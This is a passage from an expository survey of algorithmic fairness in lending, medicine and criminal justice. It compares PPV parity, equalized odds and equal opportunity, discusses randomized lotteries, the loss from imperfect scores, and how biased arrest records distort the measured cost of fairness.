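| Sufficiency, two groups of 1,000 | Accuracy of 72.4% | 71.7% |
| Equalized odds, ROC curves that meet only at their ends | A graded lottery | Accept everyone or nobody |

The bank's loss under PPV parity is small, but many applicants are affected. With 1,000 applicants in group 0 and 100 in group 1, about 12 strong members of group 1 gain a loan and about 110 members of group 0 lose theirs. Those who lose loans have success probabilities between 0.37 and 0.44, so most would default, but with Hertweck and colleagues' numbers they would still gain from a loan on average.

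In the treatment example in *Fairness vs Performance*, closing the gap completely while keeping the order within each group would spare people in group 1 whom the treatment would probably harm. But the clinic would also turn away many people the treatment would help, and the clinic's utility would clearly fall.

A milder requirement than strict order is that a stronger applicant never has a lower chance of selection than a weaker one in the same group. Graded lotteries meet this requirement and are already among the best rules under equalized odds or sufficiency, so imposing it there doesn't reduce the best achievable performance. Under PPV parity, it reduces performance as much as strict order does, because a graded lottery cannot bring a group's PPV below its base rate.

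### Lotteries between unequal candidates

People often accept a lottery as fair when the claims are equal, but it is harder to defend when one applicant is much more likely to repay than another. Weerts and colleagues list several objections. A good decision should rest on reasons the decision maker can state, people with the same file should get the same answer, and it is harder to hold someone accountable for the result of a draw. They also cite psychological research in which people found a coin toss less acceptable the more serious the decision was.

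A possible defense of randomizing is that predictions are uncertain, and Hardt and colleagues randomize only between two cut-offs, so the draw seems to settle only borderline cases. Weerts and colleagues answer that a badly calibrated score may be wrong about who is borderline, and that nothing limits the distance between the cut-offs. In the earlier example with a strict and a lenient cut-off, 45 percent of the group's repayers and half of its defaulters were in the lottery. Of the pairs of cut-offs that can be mixed to reach the same error rates, a bank could choose the one with the fewest people between them. This would reduce these numbers without lowering profit, since every such mixture earns the same amount.

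Replacing the lottery with a skipping rule would satisfy the demand for consistency only formally. Favier and Calders cite a 1951 theorem which implies that every randomized rule has a fixed counterpart with the same error rates, as long as no single file accounts for a noticeable share of applicants. A bank could decide by the last digits of the application number. The same file would then always get the same answer, but the applicant would have no better reason for the refusal. A skipping rule based on success probability is worse, because it gives some strong applicants no chance while accepting weaker ones.

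Whether a lottery is justified also depends on who gains from it. Weerts and colleagues discuss a model that predicts less accurately for one group although the groups have equal base rates. This difference in accuracy can justify using equalized odds to measure fairness, but enforcing equalized odds through thresholds only makes predictions less accurate for the better-predicted group. When an employer has a fixed number of interviews, wrongly rejecting someone in the advantaged group opens a place for someone in the disadvantaged group, which might be defensible as compensation for past injustice. When doctors have enough preventive treatment for everyone who needs it, a mistake about one patient does not help another.

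By this standard, the lottery under sufficiency is hard to justify for a bank that can lend to everyone it chooses. In Benger and Ligett's example, group 1 gets 72 fewer loans under the lottery than under a threshold with the same PPV, and nobody in group 0 gets an extra loan. The only benefit is that a refusal means the same in both groups, which may matter to third parties who rely on refusals.

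### Upper-bound rules in real data

All the upper-bound rules described so far come from simulated populations. On the COMPAS and Adult data, *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity* narrowed the PPV gap using lower-bound thresholds, with almost no loss of accuracy. Its experiment with photographs also supported lower-bound thresholds, since the condition that guarantees them nearly always held.

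Favier and Calders expect cherry-picking to be fairly common because their proof assumes a minority group whose outcomes are harder to predict, and data on marginalized groups are often worse. They ran no experiments, and they note that measuring how often cherry-picking happens would require almost perfect knowledge of the population. Their proof also relies on a specially constructed measure of performance, so it gives little indication of how often ordinary objectives lead to cherry-picking.

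Under PPV parity, an upper-bound threshold becomes likely when a small group has a high base rate and the decision maker has a low break-even probability. In lending, this would mostly affect small groups that repay unusually well. Courts are a more worrying case because Y = 1 there means someone reoffends. If a small minority has a high recorded rate of reoffending and the court considers wrongful release much worse than wrongful detention, PPV parity could lead it to release the riskiest members of that minority and detain safer ones. Baumann and colleagues object that people less likely to reoffend have the stronger claim to release. The COMPAS data came close to producing this outcome when wrongful release was treated as the worse error.

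*Fairness vs Performance* warns that an opaque model trained for both fairness and performance could adopt an upper-bound rule unnoticed. An auditor with reliable probability estimates can check by comparing the average success probability of a group's accepted members with that of the whole group. If the accepted members are weaker on average, the model has passed over stronger candidates for weaker ones in a way that no graded lottery could. If they are stronger, the auditor still has to check acceptance rates at each level of probability, because the model may be skipping some people.

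## What happens when the probabilities or the recorded outcomes are wrong

The theorems so far assume that the decision maker knows everyone's true success probability. A bank has only estimates from a model trained on past cases. If the model is poor, the bank loses profit, but it can discover this by comparing predictions with outcomes. If the data on past cases record the wrong outcome, the predictions can match the recorded outcomes perfectly while the decisions are bad.

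### The loss from an imperfect score

Hardt and colleagues limit how much a bank can lose by using an estimated score R instead of the true probability p under equalized odds. They first define a distance between the two:

distance = the largest value of |P(R > s | A = a, Y = y) − P(p > s | A = a, Y = y)|

over all cut-offs s, both groups and both outcomes. If an error costs at most 1, the best rule based on R has an expected loss at most 2√2 × distance above that of the best rule based on p. With a distance of 0.01, the bank loses at most 0.028 per applicant. The same bound holds for equal opportunity.

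The proof starts from the fact that, at any cut-off, the two scores' false positive rates differ by at most the distance, and so do their true positive rates. Each group's estimated ROC curve therefore passes within √2 × distance of every point on its true curve. The estimated regions then share a point within 2 × distance of the best common point, and moving between these two points changes the loss by at most √2 times their separation.

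A poor score reduces the bank's profit, but the bank can still satisfy equalized odds exactly if it knows the score's error rates in each group. The distance is a maximum over groups and outcomes, so a score that is bad only for the repayers in a small minority is enough to make the guarantee weak for everyone.

### When correcting a finished model fails

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, show how badly this approach can do when the model is far from the true probabilities. In a version of their example, half of all applicants would repay. Group 1 contains 95 percent of the repayers and 5 percent of the defaulters. In both groups, 90 percent of repayers and 10 percent of defaulters have savings. The true repayment probabilities are:

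| | Savings | No savings |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 99.4% | 67.9% |
| Group 0 | 32.1% | 0.6% |

A model that minimizes yes-or-no errors predicts repayment for everyone in group 1 and default for everyone in group 0. Savings never change its prediction, so no later correction to the predictions can take savings into account. The bank can then satisfy equalized odds only by giving every applicant the same chance of a loan, which makes half of its decisions wrong. Lending to exactly the applicants with savings would also satisfy equalized odds, with only 10 percent of decisions wrong.

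A bank with the four probabilities in the table could find that rule by setting a threshold of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 0. But Woodworth and colleagues show that even a model that outputs a score can fail if it belongs to a limited class. A model limited to one feature would use group membership, because it predicts repayment slightly better than savings do, and the correction again leaves only a lottery. This doesn't contradict Hardt and colleagues' bound, because the distance here is at least 0.9, which puts the bound above 2.5, too large to rule anything out.

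Woodworth and colleagues therefore recommend training the model under an approximate fairness constraint on half the data and correcting it on the other half. They also prove that finding the best such classifier is computationally intractable in general, and propose an easier constraint based on correlations. Many developers instead replace the errors and the fairness gap with smooth functions. If these functions meet Song and colleagues' conditions, a nearly optimal solution to the training problem is also guaranteed to be close to the best rule.

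No finite sample can establish exact equalized odds. If a sample contains two repayers from one group and three from the other, their true positive rates can match only at 0 or 1, unless the rule uses chance. Woodworth and colleagues give a formula for a sample size that is always enough to tell a fair rule from one with a given gap. It gives about 4.1 million cases for a gap of five percentage points at 95 percent confidence, if the rarest combination of group and outcome covers 1 percent of people. Fewer cases may be enough in practice, but small groups make the criterion hard to check.

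### A comparison of 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested whether such failures occur in real data. They trained about 11,000 models for 11 evaluation tasks on six datasets, five from the US Census Bureau and one on medical spending. For each task they trained 20 combinations of four standard model types and five fairness methods, each with 50 random settings. The main tests compared four racial groups.

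Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to post-processing in two ways. Researchers required exact equality from post-processing while allowing other methods a small gap, and they often gave the other methods a better underlying model. Cruz and Hardt removed the first problem with a linear program that finds the best post-processed rule for any permitted gap. To remove the second, they "unprocessed" each model trained for fairness, choosing new group thresholds with no fairness requirement to see how accurate the model's scores were.

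They then picked the most accurate model for each task and post-processed it to reach every level of the gap. The resulting rules matched or beat all the other models, within statistical error. Most of the fairness methods had used extra computation without achieving a better combination of accuracy and equal error rates.

In three of the five main census tasks, however, a fairness method produced the most accurate model. Such a method can produce better scores, but a developer still gets the best results by setting the thresholds afterwards.

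Cruz and Hardt suggest that modern methods get close to the true probabilities on data of this kind, which would explain why the counterexamples don't appear. They tested only equalized odds, and only on tables of features such as age and occupation, not images or text. They also left out the COMPAS data because of known problems with how it measures reoffending.

### Sufficiency with estimated scores

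For sufficiency, the evidence comes from Benger and Ligett, who applied their algorithm to California census data. The task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with men and women as the groups. They trained a logistic regression, sorted its predictions for each sex into 100 bins, and used the share of high earners in each bin as the score. They calculated these shares using people outside the training data, so that the scores wouldn't look more accurate than they were. They repeated the test over 100 random splits of the data.

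| | No constraint | Sufficiency algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Average PPV gap | 0.0361 | 0.0048 |
| Average FOR gap | 0.0329 | 0.0037 |
| Accuracy | 0.8190 | 0.8167 |

The gaps remain because the scores are only approximately calibrated on new people. Benger and Ligett prove that each gap is at most twice the largest calibration error. A group's positive predictive value (PPV) is an average over the bins from which the rule accepts people. If every bin is off by at most 0.03, each group's PPV is also off by at most 0.03, so two groups can differ by at most 0.06. Errors in different bins partly cancel, which helps explain why the measured gaps are so small.

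### Estimating the best achievable trade-off

Sharma and colleagues estimate the lowest possible error rate at each size of gap by setting the group thresholds on one part of the data and measuring the error rate and the gap on the other. If the probabilities are correct, the estimates converge to the true curve as the data grow. The error bounds are again looser for small groups. With the same penalty on the gap under statistical parity, the bound on the average error in the threshold is about 44 times as large for a group with 5 percent of the data as for one with half.

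On the Adult data, the curve estimated with probabilities from a logistic regression still lay below the error rates of all the competing methods. But the curve is a true limit only if the probabilities are right. A model that gives everyone the base rate of 30 percent implies that no rule can have an error rate below 30 percent, although a better model could. An overconfident model that outputs only 0 and 1 implies that perfect prediction is possible.

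The threshold search in *Fairness vs Performance* doesn't require calibrated scores if it runs on test cases with known outcomes. But choosing rules and measuring their performance on the same cases makes the best rules look somewhat better than they are. Both methods depend on the recorded outcomes, either directly or through the model's training.

### Arrests in place of crimes

Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but their data show only who was arrested or convicted. Suppose two groups each have 100 defendants, half with a 20 percent risk of committing a violent crime and half with a 50 percent risk. Police arrest 30 percent of the offenders in group 0 and 90 percent in group 1, and they never arrest an innocent person. The court treats arrests as crimes and detains everyone whose estimated risk is above 25 percent.

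| | Risk of offending | Risk of arrest | Decision based on arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, lower-risk half | 20% | 6% | Release |
| Group 0, higher-risk half | 50% | 15% | Release |
| Group 1, lower-risk half | 20% | 18% | Release |
| Group 1, higher-risk half | 50% | 45% | Detain |

This rule is the best possible one judged by the recorded outcomes, but to meet its own aim the court should detain the more dangerous half of each group. No single threshold on the risk of arrest would select exactly those people, because the safer half of group 1 has a higher risk of arrest than the more dangerous half of group 0.

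A calibration test would not reveal the problem, because police arrest 45 percent of the people with a score of 45 percent, and the other scores are equally accurate. Multicalibration or more data of the same kind would only make the scores match the arrest record more closely.

A model that ignored group membership would do better here. It would give the higher-risk half of each group a score of 30 percent and the lower-risk half 12 percent, and the court's threshold would produce the right decisions. But its scores would fail a calibration test, because police arrest 15 percent of people scored at 30 percent in group 0 and 45 percent in group 1.

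Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, give a general condition for leaving information out of a model. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a more heavily policed neighborhood, that person probably committed fewer crimes. If the neighborhood itself has little effect on crime, that person is also less likely to offend again but more likely to be arrested. Adding the neighborhood to the model then improves its predictions of arrest and worsens its predictions of crime. In simple models, this happens whenever a feature is related to the recorded outcome in one direction and to the true outcome in the other, among people who are alike in the model's other features.

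Rambachan and colleagues' result that better information never lowers the best achievable welfare therefore holds only if the information is about the outcome that matters. This condition is hard to apply because nobody observes how the information relates to the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had real arrest data on 25,918 people but had to simulate their offenses, and which features the model should use depended on the researchers' assumptions about neighborhoods and crime.

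Surveys can partly fill this gap. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) uses national surveys of crime victims and drug use to estimate how often each type of crime leads to an arrest in each part of the population. Dividing the number of arrests by this rate gives an estimate of the number of crimes. In the example, 10.5 arrests at a rate of 30 percent and 31.5 arrests at a rate of 90 percent both give an estimate of 35 offenders. The method works for whole groups but cannot show which individuals committed the unrecorded crimes.

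### When equal opportunity recovers the best rule

A fairness criterion can sometimes correct a biased record even if nobody knows how large the bias is. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove this for equal opportunity. They study an employer or lender whose data are correct for one group and biased against a disadvantaged group in one or both of these ways:

- Good applicants from the disadvantaged group are missing from the data at random.
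- The data record good applicants from that group as bad, again at random.

Neither bias changes the TPR of a given rule. If a rule accepts 80 percent of a group's good applicants, it also accepts 80 percent of any random sample of them. So if the truly best rule satisfies equal opportunity on correct data, it also does so on the biased data.

The best rule must also look better on the biased data than every other rule that satisfies equal opportunity. Suppose the disadvantaged group makes up 30 percent of the data, 80 percent of the people whom the best rule accepts are good, and 60 percent of the group's good applicants are recorded as bad. Then only 32 percent of the people the rule accepts from that group appear to be good, and an unconstrained employer would refuse the whole group. Under equal opportunity, the employer could refuse the whole group only by refusing everyone in the other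 group as well, which would be far worse for it.

Let q be the disadvantaged group's share of the data before any bias, e the error rate of the best rule, and m the share of good applicants recorded as bad. If nobody is missing, equal opportunity recovers the best rule when

(1 − q)(1 − 2e) + q × ((1 − e)(1 − 2m) − e) > 0.

In the example, the left-hand side is 0.42 − 0.11 = 0.31. If the disadvantaged group makes up at most a quarter of the population and the best rule errs less than a third of the time, equal opportunity works no matter how strong the two biases are. When the conditions fail, the employer accepts everyone or refuses everyone.

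Other corrections work in fewer cases:

| | Good applicants missing | Good applicants recorded as bad | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Works | Works | Works |
| Equalized odds | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Giving the group's recorded good applicants more weight | Works | Works | Fails |

Equalized odds fails when outcomes are mislabeled because good applicants recorded as bad count as false positives when the employer accepts them. In the court example, the best rule detains 38 percent of the people who would not offend in each group. But its false positive rate calculated from the recorded outcomes is 47 percent in group 0 and 40 percent in group 1, so equalized odds would rule it out.

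Statistical parity fails when good applicants are missing from the data, because the best rule then accepts a smaller share of those who remain. Blum and Stangl say it fails under mislabeling too, but their argument doesn't support this. Mislabeling removes nobody, so the best rule still accepts the same share of each group.

All these results assume that the groups have equal true base rates and that the best rule is equally accurate for both. In the earlier example, where 20 members of one group and 50 of the other were high-risk, the best rule had TPRs of 56 and 83 percent, so equal opportunity would have ruled it out even with perfect records. The results also assume that the bias is random. If police mostly overlook crimes by people who seem low-risk, the TPR calculated from the records no longer matches the true TPR.

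*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the approach to other criteria, kinds of bias and types of model. The general result for equal opportunity still requires that the truly best rule already be fair. A decision maker therefore needs outside evidence that the groups are alike, because an accurate record of two different groups can look exactly like a biased record of two similar ones.

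### Whether the measured cost of fairness is real

In the court example, a researcher who has only arrest data and counts arrests as crimes would find that the unconstrained rule has a utility of 10 and the best rule under equal opportunity has a utility of 5. When utility is calculated from actual crimes, equal opportunity raises it from 12.5 to 25, because it leads the court to detain the higher-risk half of each group.

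*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* makes this objection to the cost estimates from Broward County. It argues that "error rates are a bad metric for the cost of fairness" when the record is biased. Using causal methods, it finds that the COMPAS data are racially biased and that common prediction models make the bias worse. It concludes that fairness constraints can correct these distortions and need not make predictions of violent crime less accurate.

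The first half of the argument is sound, since a loss measured in arrests need not be a loss in public safety. But according to the article, no reliable data exist on who commits crimes. That makes it equally hard to show that a constraint improves predictions of crime. The argument is a reason to doubt the measured loss, but it does not show that the real loss is zero.

The size of the bias probably differs between crimes. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that arrests for minor offenses such as drug crimes can give biased risk estimates, and that many tools still count them. The Broward County estimates used arrests for violent crime. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) reports that some criminologists have considered these arrests an almost racially unbiased measure of offending, but it treats the question as unsettled. If black and white defendants offended at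 equal rates and police arrested no innocent people, a black offender would have to be about 1.75 times as likely to be arrested as a white one to produce the county's violent rearrest rates of 21 percent for black defendants and 12 percent for white defendants.

*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) turns this kind of calculation into a general test. It varies the assumed bias in the record to find how much would overturn a conclusion about a tool's error rates or predictive values, and COMPAS is one of its cases. Researchers could likewise report the loss from imposing a fairness criterion as a range that depends on the assumed bias. The range could extend above the recorded estimate as well as below it, because if arrests understate the real difference between two groups, equalizing their detention rates would usually cause a larger loss than the record shows.
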